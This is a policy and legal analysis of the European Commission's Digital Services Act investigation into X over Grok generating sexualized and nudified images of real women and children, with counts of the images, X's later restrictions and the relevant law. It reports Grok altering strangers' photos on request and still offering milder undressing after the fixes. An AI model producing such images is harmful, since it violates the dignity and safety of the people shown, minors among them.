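# The European Commission's case against X over Grok's sexualized images

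## The Grok images on X and the two EU laws that could apply

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, and is available on X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, in transparent clothing or nearly naked, and the chatbot's account posted the results publicly. Using AI to alter a real person's picture in this way is called nudification. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, called the images illegal, ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok, and on 26 January 2026 opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on how online platforms must handle illegal content and the risks their services create. No decision was public by early December 2026. Another EU regulation,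 the AI Act, covers AI systems and models directly, and officials, legislators and researchers have disagreed about which law suits the case.

One corporate group controls both Grok and X. xAI, the maker of Grok, bought X in March 2025 and still owned it at the time of the events, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since become xAI's owner. Oregon and Virginia therefore sued SpaceX over the images in November 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). The shared ownership has some legal weight because EU law places one set of duties on whoever runs a platform and another on whoever supplies an AI model. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European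 nonprofit that investigates algorithms, treats the shared ownership as a reason to hold the two businesses jointly responsible.

### How a reply became a published image

xAI released Grok in 2023. X has built it into the platform since 2024, and image generation arrived in August of that year. By the end of 2025 there were three main ways to reach the image tools, and X's later restrictions affected each of them differently.

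The most visible way to use Grok on X was the @grok account, which replied publicly when any user mentioned it in a post or reply. If someone wrote "put her in a bikini" under a woman's photograph, the account edited the photograph and posted the result in the same thread. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, pointed out that the person targeted also received a notification of each response, so every new image reached her too.

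X had also added an "Edit image" button in late December that let users alter pictures on the platform without addressing the @grok account. Grok's own app and website, separate from X, offered Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. What people made there stayed private unless they shared it. AI Forensics found the material from Grok Imagine far more explicit than anything the @grok account posted, with full nudity and sexual acts.

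Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts mentioning @grok from 25 December to 1 January and reported the findings in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Plain requests were enough, so users did not have to trick the model.

*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student. She had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it swap the bikini for dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing back.

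Requests of this kind grew through December and surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase.

### Counting the images

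How many of those images were sexual, and how many showed children, depends a good deal on who counted and what they counted.

Bouchaud's study, the first large one, covers 20,000 images that the @grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. The sample was not filtered by content. Google's Gemini vision model checked each image for people, estimated their age and gender, and classified whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

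The study's best-known figure is that 2% of the sampled images, around 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics noted in its later brief that these people were not necessarily undressed. Bouchaud went through this subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. A few of the children in the wider subset looked younger than five. The collection was not exhaustive, and it stopped on 1 January, when the surge had barely begun.

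Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted everything the account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The Star reported that the other five leading sites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over the same period. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because "sexually suggestive" covers more than undressing, but a gap of roughly 85 to 1 is large enough to allow for considerable error. The count also covers only one day near the peak, so it cannot represent the whole period.

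The largest estimates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse and that Musk's company sued in 2023. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model scored each image for sexual content, photorealism and the likely presence of a minor. Staff then reviewed the images the model had flagged as showing a child and kept those in which the person clearly appeared to be under 18, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

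This left 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, of which 101 probably showed children. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, CCDH applied the sample's proportions to the full 4.6 million images and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualized, including 23,338 of children. The widely quoted figure of 23,000 is therefore extrapolated from 101 images. That is a reasonable basis for an estimate if the sample is random, and sampling error alone would put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors are harder to put limits on, because the manual review could remove adults the model had mistaken for children but could not find children the model had missed.

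CCDH's definition of "sexualized" was also broad. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered people in sexual positions and images with sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The researchers did not look at the prompts, so the total includes both edits of real photographs and images Grok generated from text alone. They also did not say how many images were made without the consent of the person shown.

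CCDH did not classify these 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the legal category for sexual images of children. It described them as sexualized images that "appear to depict children", as quoted by The Journal, an Irish news site. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, went further in a statement and called Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material", but he was describing the tool, not classifying the sample. CCDH passed the images of children to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that assesses such material for the police.

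By then, IWF analysts had found sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, whose users boasted of having made them with Grok Imagine. The images would count as CSAM under UK law, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). On the same day, 8 January, Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal among the images Grok generated on X. That report came two weeks before CCDH published, and other countries define illegal images differently. Still, the clearest evidence of criminal images of children pointed to the standalone tool, while the huge numbers of images came from the public account.

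The New York Times made the most conservative of the large estimates. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women. Because this estimate leaves out men and children, one would expect it to be lower than CCDH's, and the two support each other reasonably well.

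### What X changed in January, and what still worked

X made its first change on 9 January (8 January in the United States), when it limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell, but subscribers could still generate images undressing people, and everyone else could still use the "Edit image" button, the app and the website. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and practically all of them afterwards.

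Late on 14 January, X announced a second change, "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This time the rule applied to subscribers too, as TechSpot (2026) reported. X also promised to geoblock the generation of such images, which would disable it for users in countries where the images are illegal.

On the public account, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, the latter figure measured by AI Forensics. Those dates fall on or before the announcement, so some of the safeguards must have been working already. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and the website kept producing sexual content in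 private. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), the new measures caught obvious requests but missed more inventive ones.

WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reports that the magazine reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on Grok.com in June 2026. Dozens led to sexualized images and videos, some of them photorealistic and some showing celebrities or the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The files carried no creation dates, so they are better evidence that xAI was still hosting such material than that its model would still make it, though people had shared some of the links on X within days of the article. The material disappeared after WIRED asked the companies about it.

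In a much smaller later test, published by the Guardian on 1 October 2026, reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four chatbots to remove items of clothing from a picture of a woman. Grok removed her hijab but refused to remove a dress, then suggested a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). The woman was AI-generated, so the test provides little evidence of how Grok treats photographs of real people. In a November 2026 statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, X said that offenders worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that the company tightened them promptly. That account is hard to reconcile with the first weeks of January, when a five-word request was enough to get a sexualized image.

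### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The DSA is based on the assumption that users supply the content and platforms carry it. A platform is not liable for an illegal post it hosts if it does not know about the post, or if it acts quickly once it does. Other laws, national or European, define what is illegal. All platforms must give people a way to report illegal content, and larger platforms have more duties.

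The heaviest obligations under the Digital Services Act (DSA) fall on very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated X as one in April 2023. Such a platform must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design or use, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must carry out this assessment every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA lists several kinds of systemic risk, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, on the protection of minors and in relation to gender-based violence. A platform that fails to assess the risks of a new feature, or does too little to reduce them, can therefore breach the DSA even if it isn't liable for any particular image.

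X had told regulators in its risk reports that generative AI was a significant source of risk, but AI Forensics observed that the reports did not name Grok. One safeguard X listed was matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This works for images already in circulation but is of little use against new ones that Grok generates.

The risk existed before Grok. *Sexualized images on X*, by Oliver Marsh of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes accounts on X that advertised and ranked nudification apps. The DSA also requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data on systemic risks. X rejected AlgorithmWatch's request for such data in June 2025, saying the project had not shown a link to those risks.

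The Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties. National regulators supervise smaller platforms and share some of the work on large ones. X's national regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because its EU base is in Dublin. Under AI Forensics' interpretation, the DSA did not cover Grok's separate app and website in January 2026, so the most explicit of the three routes fell outside the law.

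The AI Act treats AI more as a product, and its obligations depend on how dangerous a use is. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet detailed requirements. Some lower-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, including a machine-readable mark on synthetic images. In January 2026, the mark was due to become mandatory that August. Nudification was not yet on the list of banned practices. Legislators added it later, and the ban began to apply in December 2026.

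A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those underlying chatbots like Grok. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". In this Act, the phrase refers to dangers from a model's capabilities and reach, wherever people use it, so these duties could apply to Grok's app and website as well as to X. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice for such models, which lists CSAM and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to consider.

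National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's bans and oversee most AI systems, while the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and has powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. In January 2026 the Office could not yet fine model providers, a power it gained on 2 August.

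## The Commission's first steps: calling the images illegal and ordering X to keep its records

The Commission condemned the images at its midday press briefing on 5 January 2026. The week before, Grok had answered a user's request to remove the clothing from a picture of a 14-year-old actress. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the Commission's technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, complained that Grok's "spicy mode" was showing explicit sexual content, some of it "generated with childlike images". He added, "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling. This is disgusting." Stieffatre's *European Commission takes very seriously sexual deepfakes of minors* reported that he did not say whether the Commission would take further action against X. He did remind journalists that it had fined the company €120 million a month earlier.

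Three days later, on 8 January, Regnier announced that X had to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026. Around the same time, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also criticized the company. "If they don't act, we will," she said, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes*. On 9 January, X limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. Regnier replied that this did not settle the matter.

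He responded more mildly to the broader restrictions of 14 January. He said the Commission would "carefully assess" the changes and use "the full enforcement toolbox" of the DSA if they did not protect people in the EU, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026).

On 20 January the European Parliament debated the affair in Strasbourg. Members were likely to call for stronger and faster enforcement, according to the Parliament's notice from the day before, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke for the Commission. Eunews, an Italian news site that covers the EU, quotes her in English: "This feature is unacceptable, and X has been asked to remove it." She added that the Commission was looking at other ways X might be breaking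 the DSA. She also raised the possibility of an explicit ban under the AI Act, according to Stiripesurse's *Nudification blocks*.

Virkkunen spoke of asking X to remove the feature rather than ordering it to. Before the Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, the retention order was the only step it had announced that placed a new legal obligation on the company.

### What "illegal" means here

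In Strasbourg, Virkkunen listed the AI Act, the DSA and the EU directives that protect children and women, according to *Deepfakes on X* (Pascarella, 2026). The directives matter most for calling the images illegal, because the DSA has no list of forbidden images. Article 3(h) of the *Digital Services Act* (European Union, 2022) defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. A week before the debate, on 13 January, Virkkunen had told Parliament in a written answer that national law "and, exceptionally, other EU laws" decide what is illegal (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, 2026).

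The definition is wide. It applies "irrespective of the precise subject matter or nature of that law", so content that breaches a civil privacy statute can be illegal even if nobody has committed a crime. Breaching the law of a single EU country is also enough to make content illegal. Newman (2025) noted in *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports* that Holocaust denial, which Grok had also produced, is illegal hate speech in France. The same post may be lawful elsewhere in the EU.

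Whether Regnier was right therefore depends on which of the Grok images one has in mind.

The law is clearest on sexual images of children. The DSA's preamble gives the sharing of images of child sexual abuse as an example of illegal content. A 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to make such material a crime. Its definition includes realistic images of a child in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs where the purpose is primarily sexual, so an AI-made image can qualify.

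A picture of a child in a bikini is a harder case, because it may show neither of those things. National law can go further than the directive, so some of these images may be criminal in some countries, but they are not necessarily all criminal everywhere. Commentators sometimes miss this distinction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualized images of children, which the center did not classify as CSAM.

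**Intimate images of adults.** The DSA's preamble also mentions the "unlawful non-consensual sharing of private images", but what counts as "unlawful" depends on other laws, which vary by member state. France, Germany and Spain have specific offenses, while other member states rely on general privacy or defamation law, according to Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese alliance of women's organizations.

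The European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) should narrow these differences. Article 5 requires member states to punish two kinds of publication without consent, if serious harm to the person is likely:

- publishing images that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities;
- making or altering an image so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then publishing it.

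The part of Article 5 on altered images mentions sexual activities but not intimate parts. It clearly covers a fake picture of a woman having sex, but it is less certain to cover one of her standing naked, which is what nudification typically produces. To cover the naked picture, a court would have to decide that an AI-made body shows "the intimate parts of a person" in the sense of the other provision. The preamble does not settle the question, because it also describes deepfakes as material depicting sexual activities. Article 5 also leaves out images that nobody publishes, although it covers threats to make and publish them to coerce someone.

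The directive was not yet fully in force in national law when the Grok images appeared. A directive sets a result that governments must achieve by passing their own laws, and the deadline for this one is 14 June 2027, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. Countries may act earlier or adopt stricter rules. Denmark is not bound by it. Until a country passes its own law, prosecutors there must rely on existing offenses.

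**Bikini edits of adults** made up much of what the @grok account posted, and the law is least settled on them. A woman in a bikini is not engaged in a sexually explicit activity, and her intimate parts are covered, so most such edits appear to fall outside the 2024 directive even after the deadline. Edits that show transparent clothing or sexual poses come closer to falling within it. An ordinary bikini edit may still be illegal content if it breaches a national law on privacy, defamation or the use of a person's likeness, so its legality can vary by country.

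Regnier's words fit the law better than some summaries of them. In The Record's account, he called the material illegal right after describing explicit content and childlike images. Some press reports applied the word "illegal" to images of undressed women and children on X in general, a much larger and more varied set.

### Why this was not a finding against X

An illegal image on X does not by itself put the company in breach of the DSA, because a breach depends on what the platform knew and on its precautions as a whole. Before the Commission can find a breach, it must set out preliminary findings and give X at least 14 days to respond, and it can rely only on objections that X has had the chance to answer. Regnier's statement at a press briefing was a political and legal opinion about the images and had no effect on X's liability.

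The DSA leaves orders against "specific items of illegal content", such as individual images, to national courts and administrative authorities rather than the Commission. Their power to issue these orders comes from other EU or national law, and Article 9 of the DSA sets common rules for what an order must contain. The order must name the law the image breaks, explain why, identify the image precisely (usually by its web address) and say how the company and the user can challenge it. X must then tell the authority without undue delay whether it has acted, and when.

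The order must also cover no more territory than strictly necessary. If an edit is illegal in one member state but lawful in another, the authority may have good reason to limit the order to its own territory.

Under the 2024 directive, national authorities must be able to issue binding removal orders for the images that Article 5 covers. This will help victims in countries where that power is missing or unclear. But such orders would have been a slow remedy in January, when thousands of images appeared every hour, because each order would have had to identify its target. People can also report an image directly to X. They can complain about X to the national regulator too, but that complaint concerns X's compliance with the DSA and is not a removal order.

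### The order to keep Grok's records

Article 72 of the DSA lets the Commission monitor very large platforms and expressly allows it to order them to keep all documents it considers necessary for assessing their compliance. Article 65 lets the Commission use its investigatory powers before opening formal proceedings, which is why Regnier could announce a binding order on 8 January and say in the same briefing that there was no new investigation.

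According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, he described the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", and explained that "we have doubts about your compliance". The order covers "all internal documents and data relating to Grok", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026). That is broad enough to include records on subjects other than images, and records from before the nudification surge, such as any assessment X made before it added Grok's image tools.

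It is less clear whether the order covers everything held by Grok's developers. Article 72 applies to the provider of the platform, and X and xAI began as separate companies. But the Commission's press release of 26 January, which IT-Online reprinted, describes Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X". If that is correct, one provider holds both sets of records, and the order probably covers both.

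The Commission had already ordered X in January 2025 to preserve documents about its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts people see, and about internal changes to them. It was concerned that X was amplifying political content before the German elections, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* specifies far-right content. GDN Online reports that the Commission "extended" this order when it told X to keep its Grok records, while CADE treats the two orders as similar but separate.

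The retention order required X only to keep its records, not to hand them over or change Grok. X limited the @grok account the next day, which the order did not require. The Brussels Times called the order a "preventive measure", which is accurate only in the sense that it prevents the loss of evidence, not the harm itself.

### What the Commission had already asked X about Grok

The Commission can request information under Article 67 through either a simple request or a formal decision, which differ mainly in their penalties. Fines related to these requests are limited to 1% of the company's total annual income or worldwide turnover, and apply only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

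| | Retention order | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it demands | Keeping documents | Information within a set period | Information within a set period |
| Who can receive it | The platform's provider | The provider and others likely to have information | The provider and others likely to have information |
| Fine for | Not keeping the documents | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or no answer in time |
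| Daily penalties until the company complies | No | No | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

A company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. If X did not reply, the Commission could repeat its questions in a decision and add daily penalties. X could challenge that decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission had sent X a request about Grok on 19 September 2025, more than three months before the surge in nudified images. The request included questions about antisemitic content that @grok had generated in mid-2025, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. The release does not specify whether this was a simple request or a decision, so it is unclear whether X could have been fined for not answering.

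Reports from January give different dates for the exchange. The Brussels Times says the Commission asked about antisemitism in November and X answered in December, while CADE says X answered in the week of the retention order and links the request to Holocaust denial. The most likely explanation is that there was more than one exchange. Newman reported on 20 November 2025 that the Commission had contacted X about Grok output denying that the Nazis used gas for mass murder, and journalists may have merged this contact with the September request.

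Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission had asked about Grok's image generation before the scandal, because the documents that could settle this are not public. They know only that it already had questions about the chatbot. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study that uses X as its case, found DSA enforcement "substantially opaque" because so few legal documents are available.

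The retention order expires at the end of 2026, and no renewal was public by early December. Article 72 sets no maximum period, so the Commission can extend the order again. If it does not, it can still request any records that X has, but this order will no longer require X to keep them.

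## The formal investigation of January 2026 and the earlier cases against X

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into the Grok features that X had added to its platform. The same day, it extended a case begun in December 2023 to cover X's announced switch to a recommender system based on Grok. Neither step is a finding that X has broken the law. Opening formal proceedings allows the Commission to reach a final decision and removes national regulators' power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. But Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán helped prepare the investigation and takes part in it as X's national regulator, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted.

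Regulators can still act under other laws. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry in February. SpaceX cited that inquiry as an example when it warned investors about the Grok images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

### What the Commission has to prove

The Commission suspects X of breaching Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA by failing to assess or reduce the risks of Grok and by launching critical features without first sending the Commission a risk assessment.

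Article 34, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks. These can come from the design of the service "and its related systems", or from how people use it. The platform must consider how severe and likely each risk is, and how its recommender systems, content moderation and other practices affect that risk. The Commission therefore has to find a fault in X's analysis. The images alone do not prove one, because a careful assessment can still turn out to be wrong.

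The Commission named three risks: illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Only the first depends on whether an image is illegal, so an image edited to show an adult in a bikini may be lawful in some member states and still count against X under the other two.

Article 35(1) requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The Commission's evidence on this point looks strong. Users had been able to get Grok to undress someone in an image with a plain request, and such images became far rarer once X tightened its safeguards in January, so effective measures were evidently available. X can answer that the law does not require perfect protection and that the company acted within about two weeks of the surge, but that does little to explain why the tools launched without those safeguards.

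A case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives some idea of how the Commission applies these two articles. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and probable scam advertisements were. It also found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers use, including AI-made content impersonating public figures. On mitigation, it said that Meta had failed to learn from experience, even though the risk had been identified and had stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can contest these findings. If the Commission is as demanding with X, a general statement that generative AI carries risks will probably not be enough.

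The press release appears to cite the wrong paragraph for the reporting duty. It cites Article 42(2), which concerns the details about content moderators that platforms must publish in their transparency reports. The duty to assess a critical feature before launch is in Article 34(1), and the duty to send that assessment to the Commission is in Article 42(4), which the Commission cites in its guidance on the subject. The Commission had also relied on Article 42(4) against X before. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, records that the company's first annual risk report was due on 28 August 2023 and arrived on 14 September.

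The Commission would have received any assessment of Grok that X sent, so whether X sent one should be the easiest point to establish. If X wrote one but never sent it, the supporting documents should still exist, because Article 34 requires platforms to keep them for at least three years.

The Commission must also identify a feature that was "likely to have a critical impact" on X's risks when it launched. Two candidates are image generation, added in August 2024, and the "Edit image" button, added in December 2025. X had some warning of such an impact, though it could argue that it had no reason to expect one. In March 2024 the Commission sent X a request for information about the risks of spreading AI-generated content, and accounts on X were advertising nudification apps before the Grok scandal.

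### Whether Grok belonged in X's risk reports

Suzanne Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok. Drawing on corporate law, she distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that the chatbot is either part of X's own service or a "related system". She considers the omission a breach in either case, because Article 34 covers both.

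The argument is convincing for the @grok account and the "Edit image" button, because people used both on X and the account published its results there. Even if Grok were neither part of the service nor a related system, Article 34 would still cover risks from how people use X. The argument is weaker for Grok's separate app and website, and the Commission limited its investigation to Grok's features on X.

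X could reply that Grok is another company's product, whose risks that company should assess. In May 2025, in the earlier case, X told the Commission that X Corp., the American company behind the platform, would "continue to operate independently" of xAI, its sister company in the new corporate group. But X also said that its Irish subsidiary would have exclusive authority over how the platform operated in the EU. If so, the subsidiary was responsible for deciding whether Grok should run there and for assessing the risks.

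X's better reply is that the reports did identify generative AI as a significant source of risk. The DSA does not require a platform to name every product, and it allows a proportionate assessment. The dispute would then be about how detailed the assessment had to be. The Commission could point out that Article 34 also requires the assessment to be "specific to their services", and that a tool which edits strangers' photographs in public replies poses different risks from AI images that users upload from elsewhere.

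Vergnolle also found that X, in one of its reports, called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it considered the risk under control. The rating appears to describe the risk left after X's safeguards, rather than how harmful X thought the material was. It is therefore only as reliable as those safeguards, and X's matching of uploads against known abuse images did little against new ones.

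She adds that, according to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the Commission can confirm this and hold X responsible for staffing at xAI, the team's size would support the claim that X did too little to reduce the risks. X disputes that kind of responsibility in court.

### What the 2023 case can and cannot add

The Commission opened a case on 18 December 2023 that covered several unrelated matters, and has since dealt with them separately. The Grok investigation is a new case alongside them.

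| Matter | DSA articles | Position in early December 2026 | What it can add to the Grok case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmarks | 25(1) | €45 million fine, under challenge | No evidence about Grok |
| Advertising repository | 39 | €35 million fine, under challenge; action plan accepted | No evidence about Grok |
| Researchers' access to data | 40(12) | €40 million fine, under challenge; action plan accepted | Easier independent research on X |
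| Illegal content and users' reports | 16(5) and (6), 34, 35 | No decision public | Evidence on how X handled complaints |
| Recommender systems | 34, 35 | Extended in January 2026; no decision public | Evidence on whether X's feed spread the images |
| Grok's features on X | 34, 35, 42 | No preliminary findings public | |

On 5 December 2025, in the first decision of its kind under the DSA, the Commission fined X a total of €120 million. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified, that its public archive of advertisements was hard to search, and that it obstructed researchers. These findings are not evidence that X mishandled Grok.

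The decision is more useful as an example of how the Commission gathers evidence. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how officials tested the advertising archive themselves. They found that every search took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when it returned nothing, because the tool waited for 100 two-second checks. The Commission could test Grok's image tools in the same way to see what the safeguards block now, but X's internal records are likely to be better evidence of what the company knew before launch.

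Researchers could supply more of that outside evidence if X gave them data. X had rejected 95.8% of their applications as of May 2024, according to Fabbri. It has since promised to provide free access, screen applications faster, and stop banning eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

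The Commission accepted this plan on 16 July 2026, although the board of national DSA regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of weak audit arrangements. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out, and an independent audit follows. The plan may therefore come too late to help much with the Grok investigation, particularly if X or its users have deleted the images by then.

The unresolved parts of the 2023 case are more relevant to the Grok images. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* notes that the inquiry into illegal content continued after the fine. That inquiry includes Article 16, which requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content promptly and tell people what they decided. If someone in the EU reported Grok images and heard nothing back, as the student Maddie did, that would be evidence in the 2023 case. It could also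 help show in the Grok case that X's safeguards were weak.

The extension to recommender systems concerns X's use of Grok to rank posts, a different function from making images. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*, the component is called the Phoenix scorer. The Commission will examine whether X assessed the risks of switching to Grok for ranking. That could show whether X's feed spread nudified images to more people, but not whether X should have released the image tools. The Commission has provisionally found fault with a recommender on its own, as described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

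### The court challenge and the meaning of "provider"

The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a platform but does not define the word. In the December 2025 decision, the Commission interpreted it to mean the whole economic unit that runs X. It held four parties jointly liable for the fines: X's Irish subsidiary, its parent X Holdings, the xAI holding company above that, and Musk himself. The Commission borrowed this approach from EU competition law, under which a parent company is presumed to control a subsidiary it wholly owns.

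All four have challenged the decision in three actions, which the EU's General Court registered on 16 February 2026 (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). The xAI holding company argues that it cannot be liable because the Commission never designated it as the provider of a very large platform. It also argues that the competition-law approach has no place in the DSA, and that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed (EUR-Lex, 2026, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*).

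On 24 September the US government applied to intervene on Musk's side. Its main objection is also to the meaning of "provider". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission drew in companies with "no connections to the digital services at issue". This objection may have some force in a dispute about checkmarks, but it has much less in one about Grok, which xAI makes and X's users use on the platform.

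If the court rejects the Commission's reading, the Commission might no longer be able to hold xAI or Musk liable under the DSA. It could still pursue the Irish subsidiary for failing to assess a system running on its platform, since Article 34 covers related systems regardless of who owns them.

### The possible next steps

The Commission can send further requests for information, interview people and inspect X's premises. It can also order interim measures during the investigation, for example requiring X to disable an image tool. Article 70 of the DSA allows such measures only when there is an urgent risk of serious harm to users and the evidence suggests a breach. The Commission can order them only within proceedings that could lead to a non-compliance decision, which is one reason it could not have made X turn off Grok's image editing in the first week of January.

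After 26 January that obstacle was gone, but by early December the Commission had announced no interim measures. Its press release said it might impose them "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". This suggests that it considered X's restrictions of 14 January enough to hold off. That view is defensible because the number of sexualized images had fallen sharply and urgency was harder to show. But the restrictions still had gaps a week later, and X could loosen them whenever it liked unless an order made them binding.

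X could also offer commitments, such as permanently blocking certain edits. If the Commission accepted them, they would become binding and X would avoid a fine. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, compares this outcome to a settlement. It might fix Grok's safeguards sooner, but it could leave undecided whether X broke the law.

Otherwise, the next formal step is preliminary findings. X could then examine the Commission's file and reply, and the board of national regulators would give its view before any final decision. In a non-compliance decision, the Commission would order X to end the breach and could add a fine and daily penalties for failing to comply.

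Even then, changes could take a long time. Breaches of the risk duties lead to the same action-plan procedure that the Commission used in the case on advertising and research data. X's deadline for carrying out its plan in that case falls more than 13 months after the fine.

### How large a fine could be

The DSA limits a fine to 6% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. In the 2025 decision, the Commission said that this limit applies to each infringement separately. If it found three breaches over Grok, the fines could in theory reach 18% of turnover, although they would have to be proportionate.

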